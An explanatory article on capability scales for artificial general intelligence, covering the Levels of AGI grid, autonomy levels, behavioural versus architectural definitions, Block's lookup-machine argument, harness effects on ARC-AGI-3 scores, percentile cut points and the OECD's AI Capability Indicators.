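# Capability levels for artificial general intelligence: how they are set, why they are cumulative and what they measure

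## What a capability scale is, and the Levels of AGI

A capability scale is an ordered set of levels for classifying AI systems by what they are observed to do, usually in comparison with what humans can do. Researchers and companies build these scales mainly to describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI system that matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed the best known scale. It runs from no AI to a system that outperforms every human, and it separates systems built for one job from systems that can do many.

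For a long time, people asked only whether general AI had arrived, but the answer can depend more on the definition than on the systems. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI." According to *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026), the interviewer had defined AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang pointed out that nobody had said the company must last, and put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

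The same thing happened in September. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the company's new model with "Welcome to the AGI era", days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". OpenAI's charter ties AGI to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Later that month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-author of the Levels of AGI, called it premature to declare AGI achieved, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The institute, which Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. With such different definitions, Brockman and Legg could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved. The answer also has financial consequences because,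 according to Jacobs, contract clauses at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether AGI has arrived.

A yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI also leaves out most of what one would want to know about it. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, described current systems as very good at some things and very poor at others. Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) gives the example of a DeepMind model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while models of the same kind made mistakes in elementary arithmetic. Another reason to use levels is that AGI may not arrive at a single moment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than one step at the arrival of human-level AI.

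### The basic terms

Suppose a hundred adults who can cook each make the same twenty dishes in the same kitchen, and the same judges score every plate. Making one of the dishes, such as an omelette, is a *task*. The twenty dishes, with the rules and the scoring, form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks for comparing contestants.

If a rice cooker enters the contest and its rice scores higher than that of 95 of the cooks, it is at the 95th *percentile* for rice. A contestant's percentile is the share of a stated group of people whose score it equals or beats. This describes the rice cooker's *performance*, or depth, which is how well it does a given task, usually relative to people. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a contestant reaches a stated level of performance. The rice cooker's generality is one dish in twenty, because it cannot make the other nineteen. A home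 cook who scores around the 50th percentile on eighteen dishes makes worse rice but has far greater generality.

A *level* is a step on the scale, defined by conditions on performance, generality or both. "Competent cook" might mean scoring at or above the 50th percentile on at least eighteen of the twenty dishes. The organisers choose both numbers, and if they had picked the 60th percentile and fifteen dishes instead, some contestants would have changed level without cooking any differently.

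### The levels themselves

If the organisers ranked contestants by their best dish, the rice cooker would beat the home cook. Morris and colleagues avoid this by making a grid. The rows are levels of performance. The columns separate narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks such as learning new skills. (Metacognition is the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking.)

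| Level | Performance condition | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software; compilers, which translate program code | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU, which obeyed typed commands about toy blocks | The chatbots ChatGPT and Bard; Meta's language model Llama 2 |
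| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | The voice assistants Siri and Alexa; IBM's question-answering system Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess); AlphaGo (the board game Go) | None yet |
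| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures); the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

These placements date from September 2023 and describe the chatbots available then, so the empty cells don't show whether the models of 2026 have reached those levels. The wording has changed in one place since the first version, when Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" instead of "Exceptional".

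"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues consider Level 2 in the general column, Competent AGI, closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, so the older yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI is roughly the question of whether it has reached Level 2.

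Language models appear twice in the grid. In 2023 the best of them wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, so they appear in the narrow column for those tasks. They were still at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made their general level 1. A general system's level therefore reflects its performance on most tasks, and it can perform well above that level on some.

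The placements are also less exact than the percentages that define the levels. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert, which requires at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its images were of higher quality than most people can draw. That compares it with people in general rather than skilled adults, and "most" can mean far less than 90%. They kept it out of Level 4 because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text, which is a sensible judgement but also involves no percentile. Nobody appears to have compared its images with those of a sample of illustrators. Morris and colleagues call the rating an estimate, and the other entries in the grid should probably be treated as estimates too.

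Level 5 differs from the other levels because it requires a system to outperform every human, rather than a percentile of skilled adults. AlphaFold qualifies as a narrow Level 5 system because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. A general Level 5 system would do a wide range of tasks better than any human could. Morris and colleagues add that it might do things humans cannot do at all, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. Genewein and colleagues, in a paper from the same laboratory that Legg also co-authored, set a higher bar for superintelligence. They define it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and a machine could outperform every individual person but still do worse than a well-run company of ten thousand.

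### Six principles

Before drawing the grid, Morris and colleagues went through nine existing definitions of AGI and drew from them six principles for a usable one:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, leaving aside the process by which it does it.
2. It should require both generality and performance, and treat them as separate quantities.
3. It should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks without demanding physical ones, so the cooking contest above would not count.
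4. It should ask whether a system has the potential to do the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to work on them.
5. Testers should choose tasks that resemble what people do and value in real life, a property known as ecological validity.
6. It should mark stages along the path to AGI, much as engineers did with levels of driving automation, and not a single endpoint.

The grid follows from the second and sixth principles. The others bear on how to test a system, and two of them are in tension, as DALL-E 2 shows. Morris and colleagues note that it may be Expert in theory but only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work; skilled prompt-writers were selling theirs online. It is Expert if judged by its potential, but the researchers conclude from this case that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance, not idealised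 performance. Testing under realistic conditions can reconcile the two principles without waiting for a release, but somebody has to decide how skilled the typical user is, and the level may depend on that decision.

### Capability and autonomy

Many people picture AGI as a machine that acts by itself. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, using the phrase "highly autonomous systems", as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition and cover it in a separate table, with six levels that describe how a person and an AI system divide the work.

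| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with pencil on paper | None needed |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and automates routine parts | Revising a text with a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI takes a substantial role when a human calls on it | Having a language model summarise documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
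| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads; the human guides it or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

The last column lists what Morris and colleagues call "unlocking". A capability makes a way of working possible, or likely to succeed, and people then decide whether to use it. Designers and users weigh safety and other considerations, and may choose less autonomy than the system could handle. For example, even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, a learner still needs a car without automation, an examiner needs one for the driving test, and some people enjoy driving. A manual option is also useful when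 bad weather blocks the sensors.

A general system can usually work at a given autonomy level with lower performance than a narrow one needs. An AI consultant, for example, needs Expert performance if it is narrow but only Emerging performance if it is general. This is because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. A Level 1 general system may perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks, and people can give it more independence on those. The top three autonomy levels may also require systems that can judge when to ask a human for help and can model what the human wants.

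In 2023 the researchers marked autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". By September 2026 OpenAI was presenting GPT-6 Astra as a model that fills in forms, updates customer records and installs software largely by itself, though in the same month Legg was declining to call anything AGI. This may not mean that autonomy has arrived earlier than the table implies, because Level 5 autonomy, as Morris and colleagues describe it, implies that the system acts in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. A company can sell an agent well before anyone has shown that it meets this description. The case suggests reading the last column as a set of forecasts from 2023 about when such deployments would go well.

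### What the researchers left open

Morris and colleagues attach numbers to the performance conditions but acknowledge that they attach none to generality. They do not specify which tasks make up the "wide range" in the general column, or whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They favour a broad suite covering language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social abilities and creativity. It would be a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They also leave undecided whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, they lean toward allowing tools, because the realistic alternative is a human driver who already has some assistance.

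They also don't fix the share of tasks that a system must pass. They write that a system passing "the majority" of the benchmark at some performance level can count as general at that level for practical purposes, but later they expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. In the cooking contest, the first rule would require eleven dishes and the second about nineteen. The choice also matters for real systems. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) report that leading models reach expert level on many hard tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. Such a model could be rated at one level under a lenient rule and at a much lower one under a strict rule.

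To show that a system falls short of a level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that it has reached a level is harder because that takes a benchmark, and the 2023 paper does not contain one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a DeepMind group that includes both Morris and Legg still saw no clear framework for measuring that progress and offered a test protocol as a starting point.

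A tester who wanted to place a system on the scale now would therefore have to supply the tasks and the pass mark. Other scales raise similar problems, including Legg's later, shorter one, which runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. How does anyone set the levels, and against which people and tasks? Why should a system at one level meet the conditions of every level below it, when real systems' abilities are so uneven? And does a level measure something about a system, or is it only a label?

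## Defining a level by what a system does

The first principle Morris and colleagues list is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes. Anyone with suitable tasks can then test for a level, because it depends only on what a system does. If a level also depended on how the system produces its answers, even a perfect score would not be enough to establish it.

The British mathematician Alan Turing also chose to judge machines by what they do. In 1950 he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. According to the philosopher Ned Block, Turing wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people and machines alike. Morris and colleagues agree that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks, and add that what it can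 do is easier to measure and matters more for judging its impact. But they don't adopt Turing's test, because language models already pass some versions of it and in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasons that Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues give add up to roughly this argument:

1. Testers can observe a system's behaviour.
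2. Researchers disagree about the mechanisms behind the behaviour, or cannot examine them because companies don't disclose them.
3. A system's effects on the world depend on its behaviour.
4. Therefore, behaviour should determine a system's level.

Burnell and colleagues cite David Marr for the underlying distinction. Marr was a vision scientist whose 1982 work separated what a system computes from how it computes it. A child adding in columns, a shopkeeper with an abacus and a chip working in binary all compute the same sums by different procedures. One can mark their answers without knowing the procedures, so it makes sense to grade a system only on what it computes, though Marr's distinction doesn't show that one should. Marr thought that fully understanding a system required both answers, and people who want to grade AI by its architecture also draw on his work.

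A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, including on tasks nobody has given it. Testers observe only a sample of its behaviour, such as a few hundred answers, and infer the rest. That inference can be wrong, because a system may pass a test without having the general ability or fail despite having it.

The mechanisms inside AI systems are hard to assess at present. Burnell and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose how new systems work, and that the components may be hard to separate anyway. Some definitions of AGI require consciousness, and Morris and colleagues find no scientific consensus on how to detect it. However, they acknowledge in a footnote that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, may make process-based metrics possible, and that these might matter for later definitions of AGI. Contracts or laws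 could also require companies to disclose how their systems work.

A system's effects depend on more of its behaviour than a capability level covers. They depend on what the system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks, which Burnell and colleagues treat separately from what it can do. They also depend on what it does in situations that nobody tested. Suppose two programs both score 100% on a test of a hundred sums, one by calculating the answers and the other by looking them up in a stored list. If a shop uses both programs, their effects will differ as soon as a customer brings a sum that wasn't on the test. So someone who cares only about effects still has a reason to look at mechanisms, as evidence about behaviour that the test didn't cover.

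The argument justifies defining levels by behaviour for some purposes but not others. Behaviour is the right basis for comparing systems or anticipating their effects on jobs or security. Engineers deciding what to build next, or philosophers asking whether a system is thinking, need a different basis.

### Block's lookup machine

The best-known objection to behavioural definitions rests on an imaginary machine that nobody could build. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, notes that a person can type only so many different strings of sentences in an hour, so the set of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose a large team goes through all of them and keeps those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine stores the conversations they keep. When a judge types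 a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

This machine can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, although all it does is look things up. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games may be brilliant, but they don't show that the person copying the moves can play chess.

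Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligence, so behaviour alone cannot define intelligence. He does not require machines to think as humans do. If Martians talked, wrote and traded just as we do, and psychologists then found that their minds worked very differently from ours, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

Block argues that his machine can refute a definition even if it is impossible to build, because a definition has to hold in every logically possible case. By his own rough estimate, the machine would need about 10^1500 stored conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

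That answer works against a definition of intelligence, but a capability level need not define intelligence. A defender of the Levels of AGI can agree that the lookup machine has no intelligence and still give it the level that its conversations justify, since people who talked to it would get the same replies whether or not it was intelligent. This seems right, but a level then can't be read as a degree of intelligence. That restriction matters because some researchers, such as Burnell and colleagues, write of measuring intelligence as a property of a system.

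There is also a more practical worry, which is that real systems might do partly what Block's machine does entirely. Here the impossibility of the full machine does matter, as Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, shows with some arithmetic. Say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A tester draws *k* conversations at random and passes the system only if it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the general capacity passes is then at most

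e^(−*ck*), where *c* = (1/2 − 3/4)² / (2 × (1 − 1/2)) = 1/16.

With 1,000 conversations, this is about 1 in 10^27. So a tester can infer a general capacity from a sample with very little risk of error, provided the sample is random.

Shieber then asks how long each conversation must be to rule out memorising. The storage that a lookup machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A generous upper limit on the information the universe can hold is 10^200 bits, and a lookup machine would reach that limit with conversations of about 670 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10^200. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A stored list of longer conversations wouldn't fit in the universe, so a system that keeps passing randomly chosen conversations of that length cannot be using one.

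Shieber accepts Block's logical point, and his reply makes a concession by ruling out pure lookup with a condition on the inside of the machine (no exponential storage), even though the tester can check that condition from outside. The reply also doesn't rule out a mixture of stored answers and clever shortcuts, which Block thought might be enough to imitate an ordinary, easily bored human. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, goes further and argues that the evidence against the machine's intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

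The important condition for capability levels is random sampling, but nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to sample from, and the tasks in a benchmark are chosen by people. The nearest practical substitute is to test a system on tasks it cannot have seen before. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the fixed test set with a program that generates new instances of a problem. A model has to answer correctly across the instances, and also when the same instance is presented differently without changing the answer. Passing such a test is good evidence that a model can do that kind of problem but much weaker evidence about other kinds, so a claim of generality requires testing on new tasks of many kinds.

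### When a system fails a test

Block's machine passes without understanding anything. The opposite error is to conclude from a failure that the ability is missing. Cognitive scientists use a distinction, drawn by the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965, between *competence*, the underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. (In the Levels of AGI, "performance" instead means how well a system does a task.) Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate both errors with one student who cheats and passes without competence and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They observe that researchers studying language models almost always use the distinction only to question successes.

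*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of misleading failures. A child may fail a test of understanding other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A base model, a language model not yet trained to follow instructions, may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct continuation. Test conditions can also favour people, who may get instructions and practice trials that the model does not.

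Not everyone accepts that language models have a competence separate from their behaviour. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir's view that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper suggests that if there is a distinction, it falls most naturally between the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words (its competence) and what it writes when prompted.

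A capability scale doesn't need to settle this. It can rely mostly on a simpler distinction in Block's paper, between dispositions and capacities. A disposition is a set of facts of the form "given this input, the system produces this output". A capacity adds an internal condition, so its facts have the form "given this input *and this internal state*, the system produces this output". A French speaker under anaesthetic still has the capacity to speak French but not the disposition. Levels concern capacities, so the tester has to state the test conditions, and one failure shows only that the system didn't do the task under those conditions.

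A test result is a lower bound on ability. A pass shows that the system can do at least this much, unless it came from luck, leaked answers or cheating. A system that fails might still succeed with a clearer question or a better interface. But if people can always blame the interface, no result will ever count against a system. Evaluators can check that explanation by changing the suspected condition and running the test again. If the score doesn't change, that condition doesn't explain the failure.

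### Levels set by architecture

The alternative is to define levels by how a system works. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, propose five levels of AGI that depend on how far a system implements five architectural "pillars":

- embodied sensory fusion, which combines several senses through a body;
- core directives, which act as built-in drives;
- dynamic schemata, which are structures of knowledge that the system creates and revises;
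- many interconnected expert modules;
- an orchestration layer that coordinates them.

They name a sixth component, interconnectedness, but have no independent measure of it, so it doesn't enter into the levels.

Critics of behavioural levels have two main complaints. The first is that a percentile gives engineers no guidance on what to build. This is true, but a measure can be useful without giving such guidance. The second, more serious complaint is that a benchmark score mixes the capacity to learn with exposure to the material. People don't usually consider an adult unintelligent for not knowing a subject they have never encountered. A system, however, may fail because it lacks the capacity or because its training data didn't cover the subject, and the reason can't be determined from the score alone.

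Subasioglu and Subasioglu think this problem affects any assessment based on what a system can currently do. It does affect tests of knowledge. But learning is also something a system does, and a tester can measure it by putting the system in an unfamiliar situation and counting how many attempts it needs. Such a test reduces the role of exposure and is still entirely behavioural.

An architectural scale can settle questions about how a system is organised, such as whether it revises a single structure of knowledge without retraining. The answers don't depend on test scores, and they might explain why the system fails at something. But the scale doesn't measure how well the system does anything. Subasioglu and Subasioglu themselves say that human-like and human-level intelligence are logically independent, so a machine could have all five pillars and play poor chess, or have none and outperform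 every human. They also leave open whether their Level 5 is sufficient for what they call true intelligence. Outsiders would struggle to apply the scale to a system whose developer keeps the design secret. Block's Martians are a problem for the scale, since they would be intelligent even if their minds contained none of the pillars.

The behavioural scale is the better choice for most people who ask what level a system has reached, but it is less purely behavioural than it looks.

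### The calculator at Level 0

In "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", although a pocket calculator meets their percentage threshold for narrow Level 5, "Superhuman". That level requires only that a system outperform everyone at a clearly scoped task. Arithmetic is such a task, and no human is as fast and accurate at it as a calculator. The chess program Stockfish is at narrow Level 5 because it meets the same requirement.

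The calculator's answers don't explain a gap of five levels, so the reason has to be that a calculator isn't AI. That depends on how it works, or perhaps on which programs the field has traditionally called AI. Even if it depends on how the calculator works, it is hard to say which difference matters, because SHRDLU, the program that moved toy blocks, also followed hand-written rules and is at Level 1.

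Amazon Mechanical Turk is a similar case in the general column. It is at Level 0 because people do the work, although a marketplace of skilled adults might well count as Competent if judged by output alone. Excluding it is sensible, for the same reason that Block doesn't credit a two-way radio for the intelligent remarks it transmits, but the exclusion again depends on mechanism.

The most natural defence is to treat Level 0 as an entry condition rather than the lowest level of performance, because it has no performance requirement. Someone first decides whether a thing is AI, which depends partly on its mechanism, and then ranks the things that qualify by their behaviour. Alternatively, Morris and colleagues could apply their first principle strictly and move the calculator to narrow Level 5. That would sound odd but do little harm, since narrow levels don't measure general intelligence.

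The choice hardly matters for a calculator alone, but it matters more for a language model that uses one for arithmetic. The model may be unreliable at long multiplication while the product that contains both never makes a mistake, so a tester has to decide whether to rate the model or the product.

### The model or the whole system

A language model needs software, called a *harness*, to take a test. The harness sends the model its instructions, passes on its answers, and may supply tools and memory. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can affect a model's score.

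The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline, which is the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, its efficiency is one half, and the scoring rule squares this to give 25%. Later levels of a game count for more than early ones. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a system finished 60% of the games.

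At the launch in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. The Foundation kept specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard, with good reason. With a harness from Duke University, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. Researchers had designed the harness around a few of the public games, so the high score partly reflected their own intelligence, much as the intelligence of Block's machine belongs to its programmers.

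But a minimal harness can also hide an ability. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded its model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When the company reran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained and older material summarised instead of deleted, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. (OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.) A complaint that the interface hides an ability needs this kind of test, and here the result supported the complaint. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that harnesses made for the benchmark remained off limits but general settings open to all users were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

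By September, ARC Prize was reporting two results. Its testing policy describes a Standard harness, which is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter, which uses the company's own methods for managing context. For Astra, the adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

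| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published headline figures, 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both runs use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra did far better than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

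Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness can be compared with other models' scores because every company's model uses the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was a mistake, because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% still shows a very large improvement. However, 62.7% is only a lower bound on what Astra can do.

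The 99.9% result supports the claim that Astra, with OpenAI's context management, learns these games at least as efficiently as people do. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The result also shows that most of the shortfall under the Standard harness came from Astra losing track of its earlier reasoning, not from being unable to work out the games. The adapter arguably makes for a fairer comparison with humans, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down. That argument doesn't extend to a third setup, in which Astra wrote and ran its own code, because the human testers had no such tools.

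ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it presents the adapter as an answer to a different question, so it doesn't choose between the two results. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world, so neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize doesn't claim that it is.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The recommendation still seems right for a scale based on behaviour, provided that the level is assigned to the system as tested and not to the model's name. In September, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.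 The company said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore warns against crediting Astra with everything the company's systems can do.

The harness can also change which model scores highest. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a provider adapter. With the Standard harness, it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

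## How the lines between levels are drawn

The line between two levels is called a *cut point*, and it can be a score or a condition. The best-known scales set their cut points in different ways. Levels of AGI uses percentiles of skilled adults. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes what AI systems at each level do reliably. OpenAI names a kind of system for each level, such as "agents".

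A percentile is a *norm-referenced* cut, based on how many people a system beats, while a description of what the system can do is *criterion-referenced*. If people's abilities change, a system's percentile can change even though its own abilities have not. *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that the average reading score in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, fell by about 14 points between 2022 and 2025, to 461. A program that scored 468 both times would have gone from below average to above average without reading any better.

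### Percentile cuts

Morris and colleagues put their lines at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. The gaps of 40 and 9 percentile points don't show how much a system's score must rise to get from one line to the next, because that depends on how people's scores are spread out. Suppose the scores in the cooking contest follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 10 points.

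| Level | Condition | Standard deviations above the mean | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th percentile | 0 | 60.0 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 1.28 | 72.8 |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | 2.33 | 83.3 |
| Superhuman | Better than 100% | No finite value | None |

The step from Competent to Expert is 12.8 points, while the step from Expert to Exceptional is only about 10.5. A machine that improved by ten points a year would be Competent for about 15 months and Expert for about 12 and a half, so someone who watched only the levels might think that progress was speeding up. The steps would be equal if the Exceptional line were 2.56 standard deviations above the mean, near the 99.5th percentile.

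With a different distribution, the upper step can be larger. Suppose the contest counts how many dishes a cook can make in an evening, and a few cooks are very fast. If the median is 20 dishes and the natural logarithm of the count is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 90th percentile is 38 dishes and the 99th is 64. The steps are then 18 and 26 dishes. The percentile cuts therefore have no fixed spacing, and working out how far apart two levels are requires the scores themselves.

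The higher lines are also harder to locate precisely. In a random sample of 1,000 cooks, only about ten are above the 99th percentile, so the line depends on how those few people happened to perform. In a contest with a hundred cooks, it depends on only one or two people.

The condition for Level 5, "outperforms 100% of humans", is different because a normal distribution has no maximum. The best cook in a real population has a score, but that score depends on the size of the population. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 cooks is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. The last figure assumes that scores still follow the normal distribution at one person in a billion, which a sample of ordinary size can't confirm.

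Beating everyone in a sample also doesn't prove that a system beats everyone. If a share *q* of all cooks are better than the machine, the chance that a random sample of *n* cooks contains none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *q* is roughly 3/*n*. A machine that beats all 1,000 cooks in a sample could therefore still be worse than 0.3% of cooks, which is three million people if a billion people cook.

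Comparing a system with the human champion avoids the need for sampling. This works for chess, where tournaments have identified the strongest players, but tasks such as summarising a report or calming an angry customer have no world champion. Even in chess, someone has to decide what counts as being better. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but Morris and colleagues still put it at Level 4, perhaps because it lost one of the games.

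The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises the "100% of humans" condition as abstract and difficult to measure. That seems right, but the OECD's own top level requires a system to reproduce all aspects of a human ability, which may not be much easier to test.

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

The OECD released a beta version of its indicators in June 2025. They cover nine domains, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 represents full human equivalence. The scales took five years to build, with help from a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

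The OECD would ideally have used formal tests that both people and machines take, but many abilities have no such tests. The experts therefore looked for the highest level at which AI showed robust performance, using available evidence such as benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. The size of these gaps varied widely between abilities. For language, the experts sampled half of about 40 types of task and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. For social interaction, they had few benchmarks, so they compared well-known systems on seven dimensions. Creativity had no comprehensive benchmark. For the higher levels, experts gave estimates even where they had no solid measurements.

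The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the ratings, which describe the best systems as of November 2024. GPT-4o, which appears twice, was one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Domain | Rating | Systems at that level | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models | Sound analytical reasoning; freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot AIBO | GPT-4o: a body and a sense of identity; AIBO: better problem solving |
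| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planners and model checkers | Handling problems stated in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing program AlphaZero | Intentions, self-assessment, adaptability |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The best language models | Integrating unfamiliar information; evaluating their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning step by step from interaction with the world |
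| Vision | 3 | The best vision systems | Improving from their own feedback; coping with large changes in lighting |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories | Coping with clutter and varied objects |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots; industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and collaboration with people |

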